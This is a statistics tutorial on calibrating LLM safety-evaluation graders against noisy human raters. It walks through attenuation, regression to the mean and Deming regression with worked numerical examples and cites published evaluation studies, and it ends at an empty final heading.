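# Calibrating an LLM grader against human raters when both make errors: Deming regression and the error-variance ratio

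## Two noisy measurements of the same response

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a large language model (LLM) that scores other models' responses against a written rubric. In safety evaluations, LLM graders rate how harmful, biased or deceptive a response is, and evaluators usually check the grader by asking people to rate some of the same responses. Both sets of ratings contain error. Deming regression fits a straight line to paired measurements when both contain error, but the evaluator has to know or estimate how large the grader's errors are relative to the human ones.

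Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 chatbot responses to risky requests and wants to rate the harm of each from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). The LLM grader scores all 5,000, and people score 200 of them. On one response, the grader gives a 7 and a person gives a 5. The grader may score everything two points too high, it may have given too much weight to an alarming word, or the person may have skimmed the response and missed a dangerous detail. The evaluator can't tell which from one pair of scores. With 200 pairs, the evaluator can see whether the grader scores higher than people on average, but not how much of the remaining scatter comes from the grader and how much from the people.

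### Why evaluators calibrate LLM graders

The main reason to use an LLM grader is that human grading is slow and expensive, as the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains, and the volume of evaluations keeps growing. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) used an LLM grader to score 90,000 chatbot replies for harmfulness and several other qualities. The practice has spread quickly in medicine, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

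People then rate only a sample. The responses with both a human score and a model score form the calibration set, a term that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses in the same sense. This set can be small. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 40 transcripts to check the grader in *Bloom*, their open-source tool for measuring unwanted model behaviours. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls such a set essential because an evaluator cannot correct the grader's bias without it.

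Calibration lets an evaluator read the model's scores on the human scale. If a company's policy sends every response that humans would score above 6 to a reviewer, the company needs to know which model score corresponds to a human score of 6. Often the model's scores differ from the human scores mostly by a constant. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety rated 50 responses for harm, and the LLM grader's scores averaged 18.4 points higher than theirs on a 100-point scale.

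Subtracting a constant works only if the gap is the same all along the scale. In FUSE, the gap varied. On a separate set of 50 transcripts, which tested whether models held firm under pressure, the grader scored 17 points above the experts when its verdict was "safe" and 40 points above when its verdict was "unsafe". A gap that changes like this suggests that one scale is stretched or compressed relative to the other. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a compressed human scale, with people rating bias higher than the grader did where the grader's scores were low and slightly lower where they were high. Noise in the grader's scores would also flatten the relationship between the two sets of ratings, so this pattern alone does not establish that people use a narrower scale.

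Correcting the offset and the stretch can matter a lot in practice. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM graders score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1000, and the strictest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points. Calibration against human scores cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10% in the worst case, but it did not remove each grader's disagreements about particular essays.

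A straight-line correction is riskier for some qualities than for others. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports one for retail conversations, where both graders' scores correlated above 0.9 with human scores, but finds that the graders diverged most from people on safety metrics.

### The measurement model

Two equations describe how the scores arise:

h = T + e

m = α + βT + u

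- **h** is the human score for a response and **m** is the model score. An evaluator observes only these two.
- **T** is the true score: the value the response has on the quality being rated, free of any rater's error.
- **e** is the human error. If T is 6 and a person gives a 5, e is −1.
- **α** (alpha) is the model score to expect when T is 0. If β is 1, α is the constant offset.
- **β** (beta) is the number of points by which the model score rises, on average, when T rises by one. A value below 1 means that the model's scale is compressed, and a value above 1 means that it is stretched.
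- **u** is the model's error: whatever remains of its score for that response after α and βT.

The structural line is the equation without the error, m = α + βT. If α = 2 and β = 0.7, a response with a true score of 1 has an expected model score of 2.7, and one with a true score of 9 has 8.3. Eight points on the human scale therefore shrink to 5.6 on the model's. To convert back, an evaluator computes (m − α)/β, which turns a model score of 6.2 into a human 6. The conversion is right on average, but any single score still contains the error u.

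The human equation has no intercept or slope because T uses the human scale's zero and units. α and β therefore describe the model relative to the human raters. If every rater were one point too lenient by some outside standard, T would be off by one point too, and comparing h with m would not reveal the error.

Estimating the line requires a few statistics, which we can illustrate with four responses. Suppose the responses have human scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and model scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8.

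The variance measures how widely scores spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean. The human scores have a mean of 5 and differ from it by −3, −1, 1 and 3, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 2.2, and is in the same units as the scores.

The covariance measures how much two sets of scores vary together. The model scores lie −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 from their mean of 5.5. Multiplying each distance by the human score's distance from the human mean for the same response, then averaging the products, gives a covariance of 4. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.99 here.

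The slope of an ordinary regression of model scores on human scores is the covariance divided by the human variance: 4/5, or 0.8. It is the predicted rise in the model score for each extra point of human score. (Software usually divides by one less than the number of responses when it averages, which leaves the slope unchanged.)

That slope is not β, because h is not T. In the simplest version of the model, e and u average zero, are unrelated to T, and are unrelated to each other. Then

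Var(h) = σ_T² + σ_h²

Var(m) = β²σ_T² + σ_m²

Cov(h, m) = βσ_T²

where σ_T² is the variance of the true scores across the responses, σ_h² is the variance of e, and σ_m² is the variance of u. The last two are the error variances. β equals the covariance divided by σ_T², but ordinary regression divides by the larger quantity σ_T² + σ_h² and so gives too shallow a slope, an effect called attenuation.

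An evaluator can compute the three left-hand sides from the calibration set, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns: β, σ_T², σ_h² and σ_m². Variances and covariances alone therefore do not determine the slope, so Deming regression also requires the error-variance ratio, λ = σ_m²/σ_h².

### Where the errors come from

An LLM grader normally produces text by random sampling, so the same response can score 6 on one run and 7 on the next. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) counts this variation as measurement error when an item has a single true state. The amount of variation depends on the model. When Gupta and colleagues had each transcript scored five times, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied much more.

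The wording of the grading prompt also affects how harshly a model grades. An instruction to reserve the top mark for flawless work, and to choose the lower of two marks when in doubt, makes the same model harsher. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such an instruction to imitate an unannounced change of scoring policy. Milder changes can also have effects. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the graders from strictest to most lenient stayed largely the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed much more in English (0.56).

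Scores for the same responses can also change when a new model version replaces the old one, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a threat to validity. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared adjacent versions of three models on a fixed pool of research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. Recalibration can correct the Qwen model's leniency, but it can't fix the Mistral model's nearly constant scores because they carry almost no information about T.

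Changing the grader's prompt or version tends to alter α and β as well as u, so a calibration holds only for the prompt and version used to produce it. Even with both fixed, an LLM grader has stable quirks. The UK AI Security Institute lists preferences for longer answers, certain styles and keywords, and the outputs of models from the grader's own family. A grader that overrates a response because of its style will probably do so again if it regrades that response.

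Human raters lose concentration, misread long responses and press the wrong key. They also differ in strictness. The three FUSE experts gave the same 50 responses average harm scores of 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3, and the strictest expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale. Raters may also read the rubric differently, so that one gives a 3 and another a 7 to a response containing dangerous but easily found information. Gupta and colleagues traced the largest disagreements between their grader and the human labels to jargon-heavy transcripts and differing interpretations of borderline behaviour.

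Evaluators often treat human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that, for pass/fail judgments, the grader's estimated error rates then measure how often it disagrees with the annotator, not how often it is wrong.

### Method comparison in laboratory medicine

Most of the tools for this problem come from laboratory medicine, where it is called method comparison. A hospital laboratory that wants to replace its blood-glucose analyser runs the same patient samples through the old machine and the new one. Neither gives the exact concentration. The laboratory wants to know whether the new machine reads high by a fixed amount (constant bias, the counterpart of α) or by a percentage (proportional bias, the counterpart of β). It can run each sample more than once to see how much each machine's readings vary. Some samples also contain a substance that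 interferes with one machine's chemistry every time, much as an LLM grader can mis-score a particular response in the same way on every run.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adapts a related method from manufacturing, the "gauge study", in which engineers split the variation in their measurements into parts due to the items, the measuring system and repeated measurement.

The analogy is limited because a chatbot response may not contain a definite amount of harm in the way that a blood sample contains a definite amount of glucose, whichever machine measures it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. More educated raters tended to give lower ratings, and people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Li, Mire and colleagues conclude that disagreement about harm reflects differing values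 and that averaging it away as noise loses information.

If they are right, part of e is not error in the ordinary sense. Their data don't show how large that part is, because raters' traits and the interactions among them explained only about 7% of the variance in ratings, and each person rated each prompt only once, so a settled opinion can't be distinguished from a momentary slip. The measurement model can still be used if T is defined as the average rating that a specified population would give. T and the human error variance then both depend on the choice of population.

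### An example from a published safety evaluation

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a study of social bias in stories written by language models, gives enough detail to illustrate the terms of the measurement model. The study identified 1,580 associations that recur in such stories, for example between being Jewish and working in finance. It asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5, with about eight people rating each one. The 23 language models that had written the stories answered the same question. The items are associations rather than chatbot responses, but the structure is the same as in the harm-rating case.

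The mean model rating correlated at 0.64 with the mean human rating and was only 0.11 points lower, but individual models differed by much more than that. Ordinary regression on the human means gave GPT-4o an intercept of 1.38 and a slope of 0.60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro an intercept of −0.57 and a slope of 0.93. Where people averaged 2, these lines predict about 2.6 from GPT-4o and 1.3 from Gemini, and where people averaged 4, they predict about 3.8 and 3.2. Yet the two models correlated almost equally with people, at 0.58 and 0.55.

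An average over eight people still contains error, so these fitted lines are not yet structural lines. Human ratings of the same association had a typical standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 among the 23 models. This difference doesn't show that the models have the smaller error variance, because an error that all 23 models make adds nothing to the spread among them. The models did have errors in common. Across nearly all providers, they rated stereotypes about age, religion, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful.

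## What ordinary regression and correlation get wrong

The effect of measurement error is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that the true scores in a large calibration set have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, which puts most of them between 0 and 8. The structural line is m = 1 + 0.8T, so the grader's scale starts one point high and is somewhat compressed. The human error variance (σ_h²) is 2 and the model's error variance (σ_m²) is 1.6. An evaluator would know none of this and would see only the two sets of scores, which have these properties:

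- The human scores have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 + 2 = 6.
- The model scores have a mean of 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 and a variance of 0.8² × 4 + 1.6 = 4.16.
- The covariance is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the correlation is 3.2/√(6 × 4.16) = 0.64.

An ordinary regression of the model scores on the human scores has a slope of 3.2/6, or 0.53. The line passes through both means, so its intercept is 4.2 − (3.2/6) × 4, or 2.07. The grader actually starts one point high and compresses the scale by a fifth, but the evaluator would conclude that it starts two points high and compresses the scale by almost half.

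### Why the slope is too shallow

The covariance of the two scores expands into four terms:

Cov(h, m) = Cov(T + e, α + βT + u) = βσ_T² + Cov(T, u) + βCov(e, T) + Cov(e, u)

The constant α drops out because it doesn't vary, and the simple model's assumptions make the last three terms zero. Dividing by the variance of h gives the regression slope:

slope of m on h = βσ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_h²)

This is β multiplied by the reliability of the human scores, σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_h²), which is the share of their variance that is not error. Here the reliability is 4/6, or 0.67, and 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.53.

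The intercept also shifts. Fontanari and Santos (2026) show in *The Same Problem by Different Names* that it rises by βμσ_h²/(σ_T² + σ_h²), where μ is the mean true score. In the example, it rises by 1.07 points to 2.07. Because the shift depends on μ, the fitted intercept depends on which responses are used for calibration. With the same grader and raters, calibrating on mild responses averaging 2 would give an intercept of 1.53, and calibrating on severe responses averaging 6 would give 2.60.

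The model's error variance appears in neither formula. On a plot with human scores along the bottom, the model's errors move points up and down, and these moves cancel on average at any given human score. Human errors move points sideways. Among the responses that people scored 8, more are 6s and 7s that a rater overrated than 9s and 10s that a rater underrated, because true scores of 8 or more are rare in this set. The average true score of these responses is about 6.7 if the scores and errors follow a normal distribution. The grader therefore gives them about 1 + 0.8 × 6.7 = 6.3 on average, compared with 7.4 for responses with a true score of 8.

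Increasing the calibration set from 200 responses to 200,000 would make the evaluator's estimate of the slope very precise, but it would still be 0.53. Reducing the human error would help. If two people scored each response and their errors were independent, the error variance of their average would be 1 and the slope would rise to 0.64.

*Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) gives a medical example with real data, relating insulin sensitivity to fasting insulin, a blood measurement that fluctuates a good deal. The uncorrected slope was −0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to −0.39. The corrected slope was −0.57, well outside that interval. However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. If the researchers had repeated the blood measurement in only 2% of the participants, the corrected interval would have run from −0.78 to −0.36. Berglund also cites a survey of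 57 articles in leading epidemiology journals, none of which corrected for the bias.

### Regressing in the other direction

An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by regressing the human scores on the model scores. The slope is then 3.2/4.16, or 0.77 human points per model point. Redrawn on the original axes, with the model score on the vertical axis, the line has a slope of 1/0.77, or 1.30, and an intercept of −1. In general,

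redrawn slope = β + σ_m² / (βσ_T²)

so this line is too steep, and now the model's error does the damage. Kane (2021), in *Symmetric Least Squares Estimates of Functional Relationships*, describes the underlying property: ordinary regression is not reversible, and the best line for predicting y from x differs from the best line for predicting x from y.

The difference matters for the company in the previous section, which wants to know which model score corresponds to a human score of 6.

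| Line | Slope | Intercept | Model score matched to a human 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression of m on h | 0.53 | 2.07 | 5.3 |
| Structural line | 0.80 | 1.00 | 5.8 |
| Regression of h on m, redrawn | 1.30 | −1.00 | 6.8 |

If the model scores are roughly normal, about 30% of responses go to a reviewer at a threshold of 5.3, 22% at 5.8, and 10% at 6.8.

When the errors are independent and β is positive, the true slope lies between the two regression slopes. Regressing m on h is correct if the human scores contain no error, and regressing h on m is correct if the model scores contain none. The shallower slope divided by the steeper one equals the squared correlation (0.41 here), so a weak correlation leaves a wide range. In the example, the data alone are consistent with anything from a scale compressed by almost half to one stretched by 30%. Deming regression uses the variance ratio λ to fit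 a line within that range, and it recovers 0.8 when λ is correct.

### Regression to the mean and false compression

Responses that people scored 8 had an average true score of only 6.7, an example of regression to the mean. If a second, equally careful person rated those responses, their scores would also average 6.7. Regressing the second person's scores on the first person's would give a slope of 0.67, so the second person would seem to use a compressed scale even though both use the same one.

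Researchers have misread this pattern since the nineteenth century. As Fontanari and Santos recount, Francis Galton found in 1886 that the sons of tall fathers tend to be closer to average height, and at first thought this was a natural mechanism that kept the population stable. He dropped that causal explanation when he realised that tall sons also tend to have fathers closer to average height. In 1933 Horace Secrist used the same kind of pattern to argue that businesses were converging on mediocrity, and the statistician Harold Hotelling showed that the argument was a fallacy. Fontanari and Santos prove that regression to the mean and attenuation, which different disciplines treat as separate problems, are the same effect when the baseline measurement contains random error.

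The same problem can arise when evaluators plot the gap between the grader and the human raters against the human score. Bland and Altman (1995) show in *Comparing methods of measurement* that such a plot will usually slope downwards even if the gap is unrelated to the size of the measurement. In the worked example, the gap m − h falls by 0.47 per point of human score, but by only 0.2 per point of true score. Even with no compression (β = 1), the gap would appear to fall by 0.33 per point of human score.

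Bland and Altman show this problem in 200 pairs of blood-pressure readings, one from the arm and one from a finger. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. The first correlation suggests that the finger device reads too low at high pressures, and the second suggests that it reads too high. The same can happen with grader scores. Both regression slopes in the worked example, 0.53 and 0.77, are below 1, so the grader's scale looks compressed when the evaluator sorts responses by human score, and the human scale looks compressed when the evaluator sorts by model score.

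Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference between the two readings against their average. With β = 1 and the example's error variances, that plot has a slope of −0.04, close to the correct value of zero, because the two variances are similar. Bland and Altman acknowledge that a false trend would return if one instrument were much noisier than the other.

A second human rating allows a better check, and Sunkavalli's study of essay grading used one. The 977 Brazilian essays, written in Portuguese, had only a single human score each, from an online essay-correction service. But 11 of the 12 graders also scored 1,400 English essays, 350 from each of four sets, and two trained people had scored each of these essays independently. (The provider withdrew the twelfth grader before the English part.)

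Sunkavalli used the same human scores to pick out the weakest and strongest Portuguese essays and to judge the graders. On average, the graders scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Regression to the mean would produce this apparently severe compression of the scale by itself.

Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's scores and measured each grader's gap from the second rater's scores. Sorting by the first rater still selects essays that the first rater overrated or underrated, but those errors no longer enter the gap. In the measurement model, the slope of the gap is (β − 1) multiplied by the first rater's reliability. It is zero when β is 1, and otherwise it has the right sign but is too close to zero. In the worked example it would be −0.13, while the true value is −0.2.

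The results differed across the four sets:

- **Set 1:** All 11 graders compressed the scale. The median slope was −0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5.
- **Set 7:** All 11 graders compressed the scale, with a median slope of −3.28 on a range of 12.
- **Set 2:** Sunkavalli found no compression.
- **Set 8:** The pattern reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a range of 25. These were long narrative essays.

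Some of the compression is therefore real, but the same graders can compress one scale and stretch another. Sunkavalli treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds. Where compression is real, subtracting a constant leaves weak essays overrated and strong ones underrated. A harm grader with the same fault would score mild harms too high and severe ones too low.

### What correlation leaves out

Evaluators often report the correlation between model and human scores as a measure of the grader's quality. Under the measurement model with independent errors and a positive β, the correlation is

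r = √(reliability of h × reliability of m)

The human reliability in the example is 0.67, and the model's is β²σ_T²/(β²σ_T² + σ_m²) = 2.56/4.16, or 0.62. The correlation is the square root of their product, 0.64. The structural line is straight, so only the errors keep the correlation below 1, and the human errors account for much of the shortfall. A perfect grader, whose score always equalled T, would correlate at √0.67 = 0.82 with these human scores. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, likewise note that even a perfect new medical instrument will not agree with the old one if the old one is more variable.

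A grader can also correlate better with a human rater than a second human does. In the example, two equally noisy people would correlate at 0.67, well below the perfect grader's 0.82. In Sunkavalli's English essays, the two trained raters correlated at between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the set, and the best grader's correlation with one of them was usually lower. On set 8, however, the best grader reached 0.69 while the other human reached 0.62. A grader can beat a second person on this measure just by being more consistent, and it could also do so by sharing some of the first person's errors.

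Correlation also depends on which responses the evaluator includes. If the true scores in the example had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the correlation would drop from 0.64 to 0.31 with the same grader, raters and errors. The drop was smaller in Bland and Altman's 1986 data on two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94 overall, but at 0.88 among people with low readings and 0.90 among people with high ones. An evaluator who fills a calibration set with obviously harmless and obviously dangerous responses will get a high correlation, but it is little evidence of how well the grader matches the raters on borderline cases.

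Adding 3 to every model score, or doubling every score, does not change r. Despite their correlation of 0.94, the two breathing meters could differ by almost 80 litres per minute in either direction, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use. The same problem appears in Sunkavalli's Portuguese results, where all 12 LLM graders correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.50, scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.53, scored them 189 points below. These were the most lenient and the strictest of the 12, and choosing between them by correlation would ignore the 219-point difference in their average scores.

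Rank correlation can likewise miss a difference in scale. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied the use of language models to make decompiled code (source code that software reconstructs from a finished program) easier to read. An LLM grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the usefulness of the raw and the improved code from 1 to 5. One volunteer, who did not know the study's hypotheses, rated 20 of the same pairs. The two agreed fairly well on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They disagreed about how much the improvement was worth:

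| Rater | Raw code | Improved code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM grader | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The grader's gap was 2.8 times as large. Random slips in individual ratings can't easily explain this, because they tend to cancel in the average of each group. The grader may stretch the whole scale, or it may score raw decompiled code too low, since most of the disagreement was over the raw versions. The volunteer may also have rated those versions too generously. The evidence is weak because the volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, Asjad had not registered the comparison in advance, and only a quarter of the ratings came out the same when the volunteer rated four pairs a second time. Still, the grader's gap was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs. Asjad concludes that evaluators should check an LLM grader's effect sizes as well as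 its rankings.

### When ordinary regression is the right tool

An evaluator who only wants to know whether model and human scores are related doesn't need the structural line and can test whether the ordinary slope differs from zero. Berglund notes that attenuation shrinks the slope but can't make it exactly zero when a real relationship exists, although it does make the relationship harder to detect.

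The more important exception is prediction. Suppose the evaluator has a model score of 7 for a response that no person has rated, and wants to guess what a person would give it. If the response comes from the same population as the calibration set, the right tool is the ordinary regression of h on m:

predicted h = 0.77 + 0.77m

This gives 6.2. Inverting the structural line gives (7 − 1)/0.8 = 7.5, which is too high because an unusually high model score is probably due in part to positive error, which the regression allows for. Over the whole population, the regression's errors in predicting the human score have a standard deviation of 1.88 points, compared with 2.12 for the structural line and 2.45 for always guessing the human mean. As long as the human and model errors are unrelated, the same regression also gives the best linear estimate of T, because the model score can't predict the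 human error.

The regression of human scores on model scores also matters for estimating the average human label. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the most precise estimator that combines a calibration set with a larger set of model scores uses the expected human label at each model score.

Educational testers have long had trouble distinguishing prediction from aligning two scales. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, quotes a textbook that wrongly describes aligning two test forms as regression. Testers often align scales by matching their means and standard deviations, and Moses calculates how well the aligned scores predict individual results. At a correlation of 0.8 or more, they predict almost as well as regression does. At 0.5, they predict no better than guessing the mean, and below that they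 predict worse.

A prediction line, however, applies only to the population it was fitted on. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on a broad mixture of responses and then applies the line to a narrower set in which the true scores have a variance of 1. The structural line is still m = 1 + 0.8T, but the covariance is now 0.8 and the variance of the model scores is 0.64 + 1.6 = 2.24, so the correct slope of h on m falls from 0.77 to 0.36.

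A change in the mean causes a different error, which matters when evaluators compare AI systems. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot and the mean true harm of its responses falls from 4 to 2. The mean model score falls from 4.2 to 2.6. The old prediction line converts 2.6 to a human score of 2.8, so the evaluator would report an improvement of 1.2 points when the real improvement was 2. The structural line gives the correct mean harm, (2.6 − 1)/0.8 = 2.

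Epidemiologists have studied this problem because they often calibrate a cheap measurement, such as a diet questionnaire, in one group of people and use it in another. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design*, argue that a regression of true values on measured values rarely carries over between studies, whereas the process that generates the measurements often does. Their method takes the measurement process from the first study and the spread of the measured values from the second. Applied to the narrower set of responses, it works as follows:

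1. Take β = 0.8 and σ_m² = 1.6 from the calibration set.
2. Compute the variance of the new model scores, 2.24.
3. Subtract σ_m² and divide by β² to get the new variance of T: (2.24 − 1.6)/0.64 = 1.
4. Compute the new prediction slope, βσ_T²/Var(m) = 0.8/2.24 = 0.36.

The evaluator needs no new human ratings, but needs good estimates of both the structural line and the model's error variance. This extra work is not always worthwhile. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) show in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* that when researchers use the calibration to correct a slope, differences in the mean or shape of the true values do not bias the result if the variance (after allowing for other known variables) stays the same. If the variance differs modestly, the old calibration is biased but usually better than no correction.

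The prediction line also fails if the grader becomes more or less precise. In simulations of medical risk models, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019, *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction models*) found that such differences in measurement could distort the predicted risks enough to make a model clinically useless. For example, researchers often average several careful blood pressure readings, while a busy clinic may take only one. An evaluator could create the same mismatch by calibrating on one LLM score per response and later averaging several. If averaging cut σ_m² from 1.6 to 0.8, the correct slope of h on m in the original population would rise from 0.77 to 0.95, while α and β would stay the same.

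The structural line is more portable than the prediction line, but it can change too. Sunkavalli compared the graders' severity, relative to human raters, on the Portuguese and English essays and found shifts from −0.84 to +0.42 human standard deviations. The two sets of essays differ in language, genre and much else, but severity shifted almost as much, from −0.79 to +0.41, when the graders gave the same Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones. An evaluator who applies a calibration to a new kind of response or a new rubric therefore needs some new human ratings to check that the line still holds.

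## How Deming regression fits the line, and why it needs the variance ratio

Deming regression fits a line whose slope lies between those of the two ordinary regressions, which are 0.53 and 1.30 in the worked example. The variance ratio λ determines where in that range the slope falls.

### Five equations and six unknowns

The variances and covariance of the scores give three equations for four unknowns. The means add two equations but also two unknowns, the mean true score and the intercept α. That makes five equations for six parameters (Gillard, 2010, *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*), so many combinations of the six fit the same data equally well. Every row below reproduces the example's means of 4 and 4.2, variances of 6 and 4.16, and covariance of 3.2.

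| β | α | Variance of true scores | Human error variance | Model error variance | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

In the top row, the human raters are careful, while the LLM grader is erratic and compresses the scale. The bottom row has careless raters and a fairly precise grader that scores in the same units as they do. If the true scores and both errors follow normal distributions, the five statistics describe the scores completely, so all three rows would produce the same scatter plot and more data could not distinguish them.

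Statisticians took decades to accept this, according to *Introduction and historic overview*, a textbook chapter on fitting lines and curves. Albert Madansky's 1959 paper spends a few pages on a physicist's shock at learning that such a simple problem has no solution. The usual approach is to choose the parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that the likelihood has no maximum here, because setting every true score equal to the human score and shrinking the assumed human error towards zero makes the likelihood grow without limit. Nussbaum proved in 1977 that no procedure can guarantee estimates that converge on the true line.

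The table depends on normality. Olav Reiersøl proved in 1950 that if the errors are normal and the true scores are not, the observed scores determine the slope. For example, a test set with many harmless responses and a few very dangerous ones has skewed true scores, which supply a sixth equation. In a large sample, β then equals the average of (h − h̄)(m − m̄)² divided by the average of (h − h̄)²(m − m̄), where h̄ and m̄ are the mean scores. Gillard repeats a warning that estimates based on such higher powers tend to be less precise. The formula also requires errors whose spread does not depend on T, which is doubtful on a scale with a floor and a ceiling.

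Abraham Wald proposed a different way around the problem, which is to sort the responses by one set of scores, split them into a low half and a high half, and draw a line through the two halves' mean points. According to Gillard, later work found that this method generally underestimates the slope. If the scores in the worked example are normally distributed, sorting by human score gives a slope of exactly 0.53, the same as ordinary regression and for the same reason.

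An evaluator therefore needs one fact from outside the data, which can be λ, the human error variance or the model's error variance. If the human error variance is known to be 2, subtracting it from the variance of the human scores leaves the variance of T, and the slope is 3.2/(6 − 2) = 0.8. Fontanari and Santos stress that this correction is practical because it requires no knowledge of the errors on the vertical axis. If the model's error variance is known to be 1.6, the slope is (4.16 − 1.6)/3.2, again 0.8. Deming regression is useful when the evaluator knows the ratio of the two error variances but not the size of either.

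### From Adcock to Deming

The method predates the name "Deming regression". In 1877 and 1878, R. J. Adcock looked for the line closest to the data points, measuring distance at right angles to the line. In 1879, C. H. Kummell corrected a mistake in Adcock's calculation and extended the method from equal error variances to any known ratio between them. One of Kummell's formulas contained a subtler mistake, which other authors copied into the 1950s, until Madansky corrected it.

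Hardly anyone noticed these papers at the time, and Karl Pearson reinvented Adcock's line in 1901. The Deming Institute's *Deming Regression* credits the revival to the economist T. C. Koopmans in 1937 and to W. Edwards Deming's 1943 book *Statistical Adjustment of Data*. Clinical chemists adopted the method and named it after Deming.

Kummell defended his assumption by arguing that experimenters usually know the ratio from experience. That may be true of someone who has used the same two instruments for years, but an evaluator who has just written a new rubric and hired new raters has no such experience.

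### Deriving the slope

Deming regression gives each response an estimated true score as well as fitting the line. It chooses α, β and all the true scores T_i to minimise

S = Σ [ (h_i − T_i)²/σ_h² + (m_i − α − βT_i)²/σ_m² ]

The sum penalises each estimated true score for its distance from the human score and for the distance between the model score and the line. Dividing by the error variances makes a two-point miss count for less when it comes from a noisier rater. Multiplying the whole sum by σ_m² does not change where the minimum lies, and gives

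Σ [ λ(h_i − T_i)² + (m_i − α − βT_i)² ]

so only the ratio of the error variances affects the line. The rest is calculus and algebra:

1. Hold the line fixed and find the best true score for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to T_i to zero gives T_i = [λh_i + β(m_i − α)]/(λ + β²).
2. Put these true scores back into the sum, which simplifies to λ/(λ + β²) × Σ(m_i − α − βh_i)².
3. Minimise over α. The line must pass through both means, so α = m̄ − βh̄.
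4. Write s_hh and s_mm for the sample variances of the human and model scores and s_hm for their covariance. The quantity left to minimise is (s_mm − 2βs_hm + β²s_hh)/(λ + β²).
5. Set its derivative with respect to β to zero. This gives the quadratic equation s_hm β² + (λs_hh − s_mm)β − λs_hm = 0.

Of the two solutions, the minimum is the one with the same sign as the covariance:

slope = [s_mm − λs_hh + √((s_mm − λs_hh)² + 4λs_hm²)] / (2s_hm)

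The estimated true score in step 1 is a weighted average of the human score and the model score converted to the human scale. For the response that a person scored 5 and the grader scored 7, the example's line converts the 7 to 7.5. The human score gets a weight of λ = 0.8 and the converted score gets a weight of β² = 0.64, so the estimate is 6.1.

The sum in step 2 is the one that ordinary regression minimises, apart from the factor in front. A human error of one point moves a response β points vertically away from the line, so a steeper line produces larger vertical misses even when it is correct. The factor corrects for this by dividing by λ + β².

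In the worked example, λ is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Then s_mm − λs_hh is 4.16 − 4.8 = −0.64, the square root is √(0.4096 + 32.768) = 5.76, and the slope is (5.76 − 0.64)/6.4 = 0.80. Fontanari and Santos show that the formula always gives β when λ is correct, because the expression under the square root becomes the perfect square [σ_T²(β² + λ)]² and everything except β cancels.

### What each value of λ assumes

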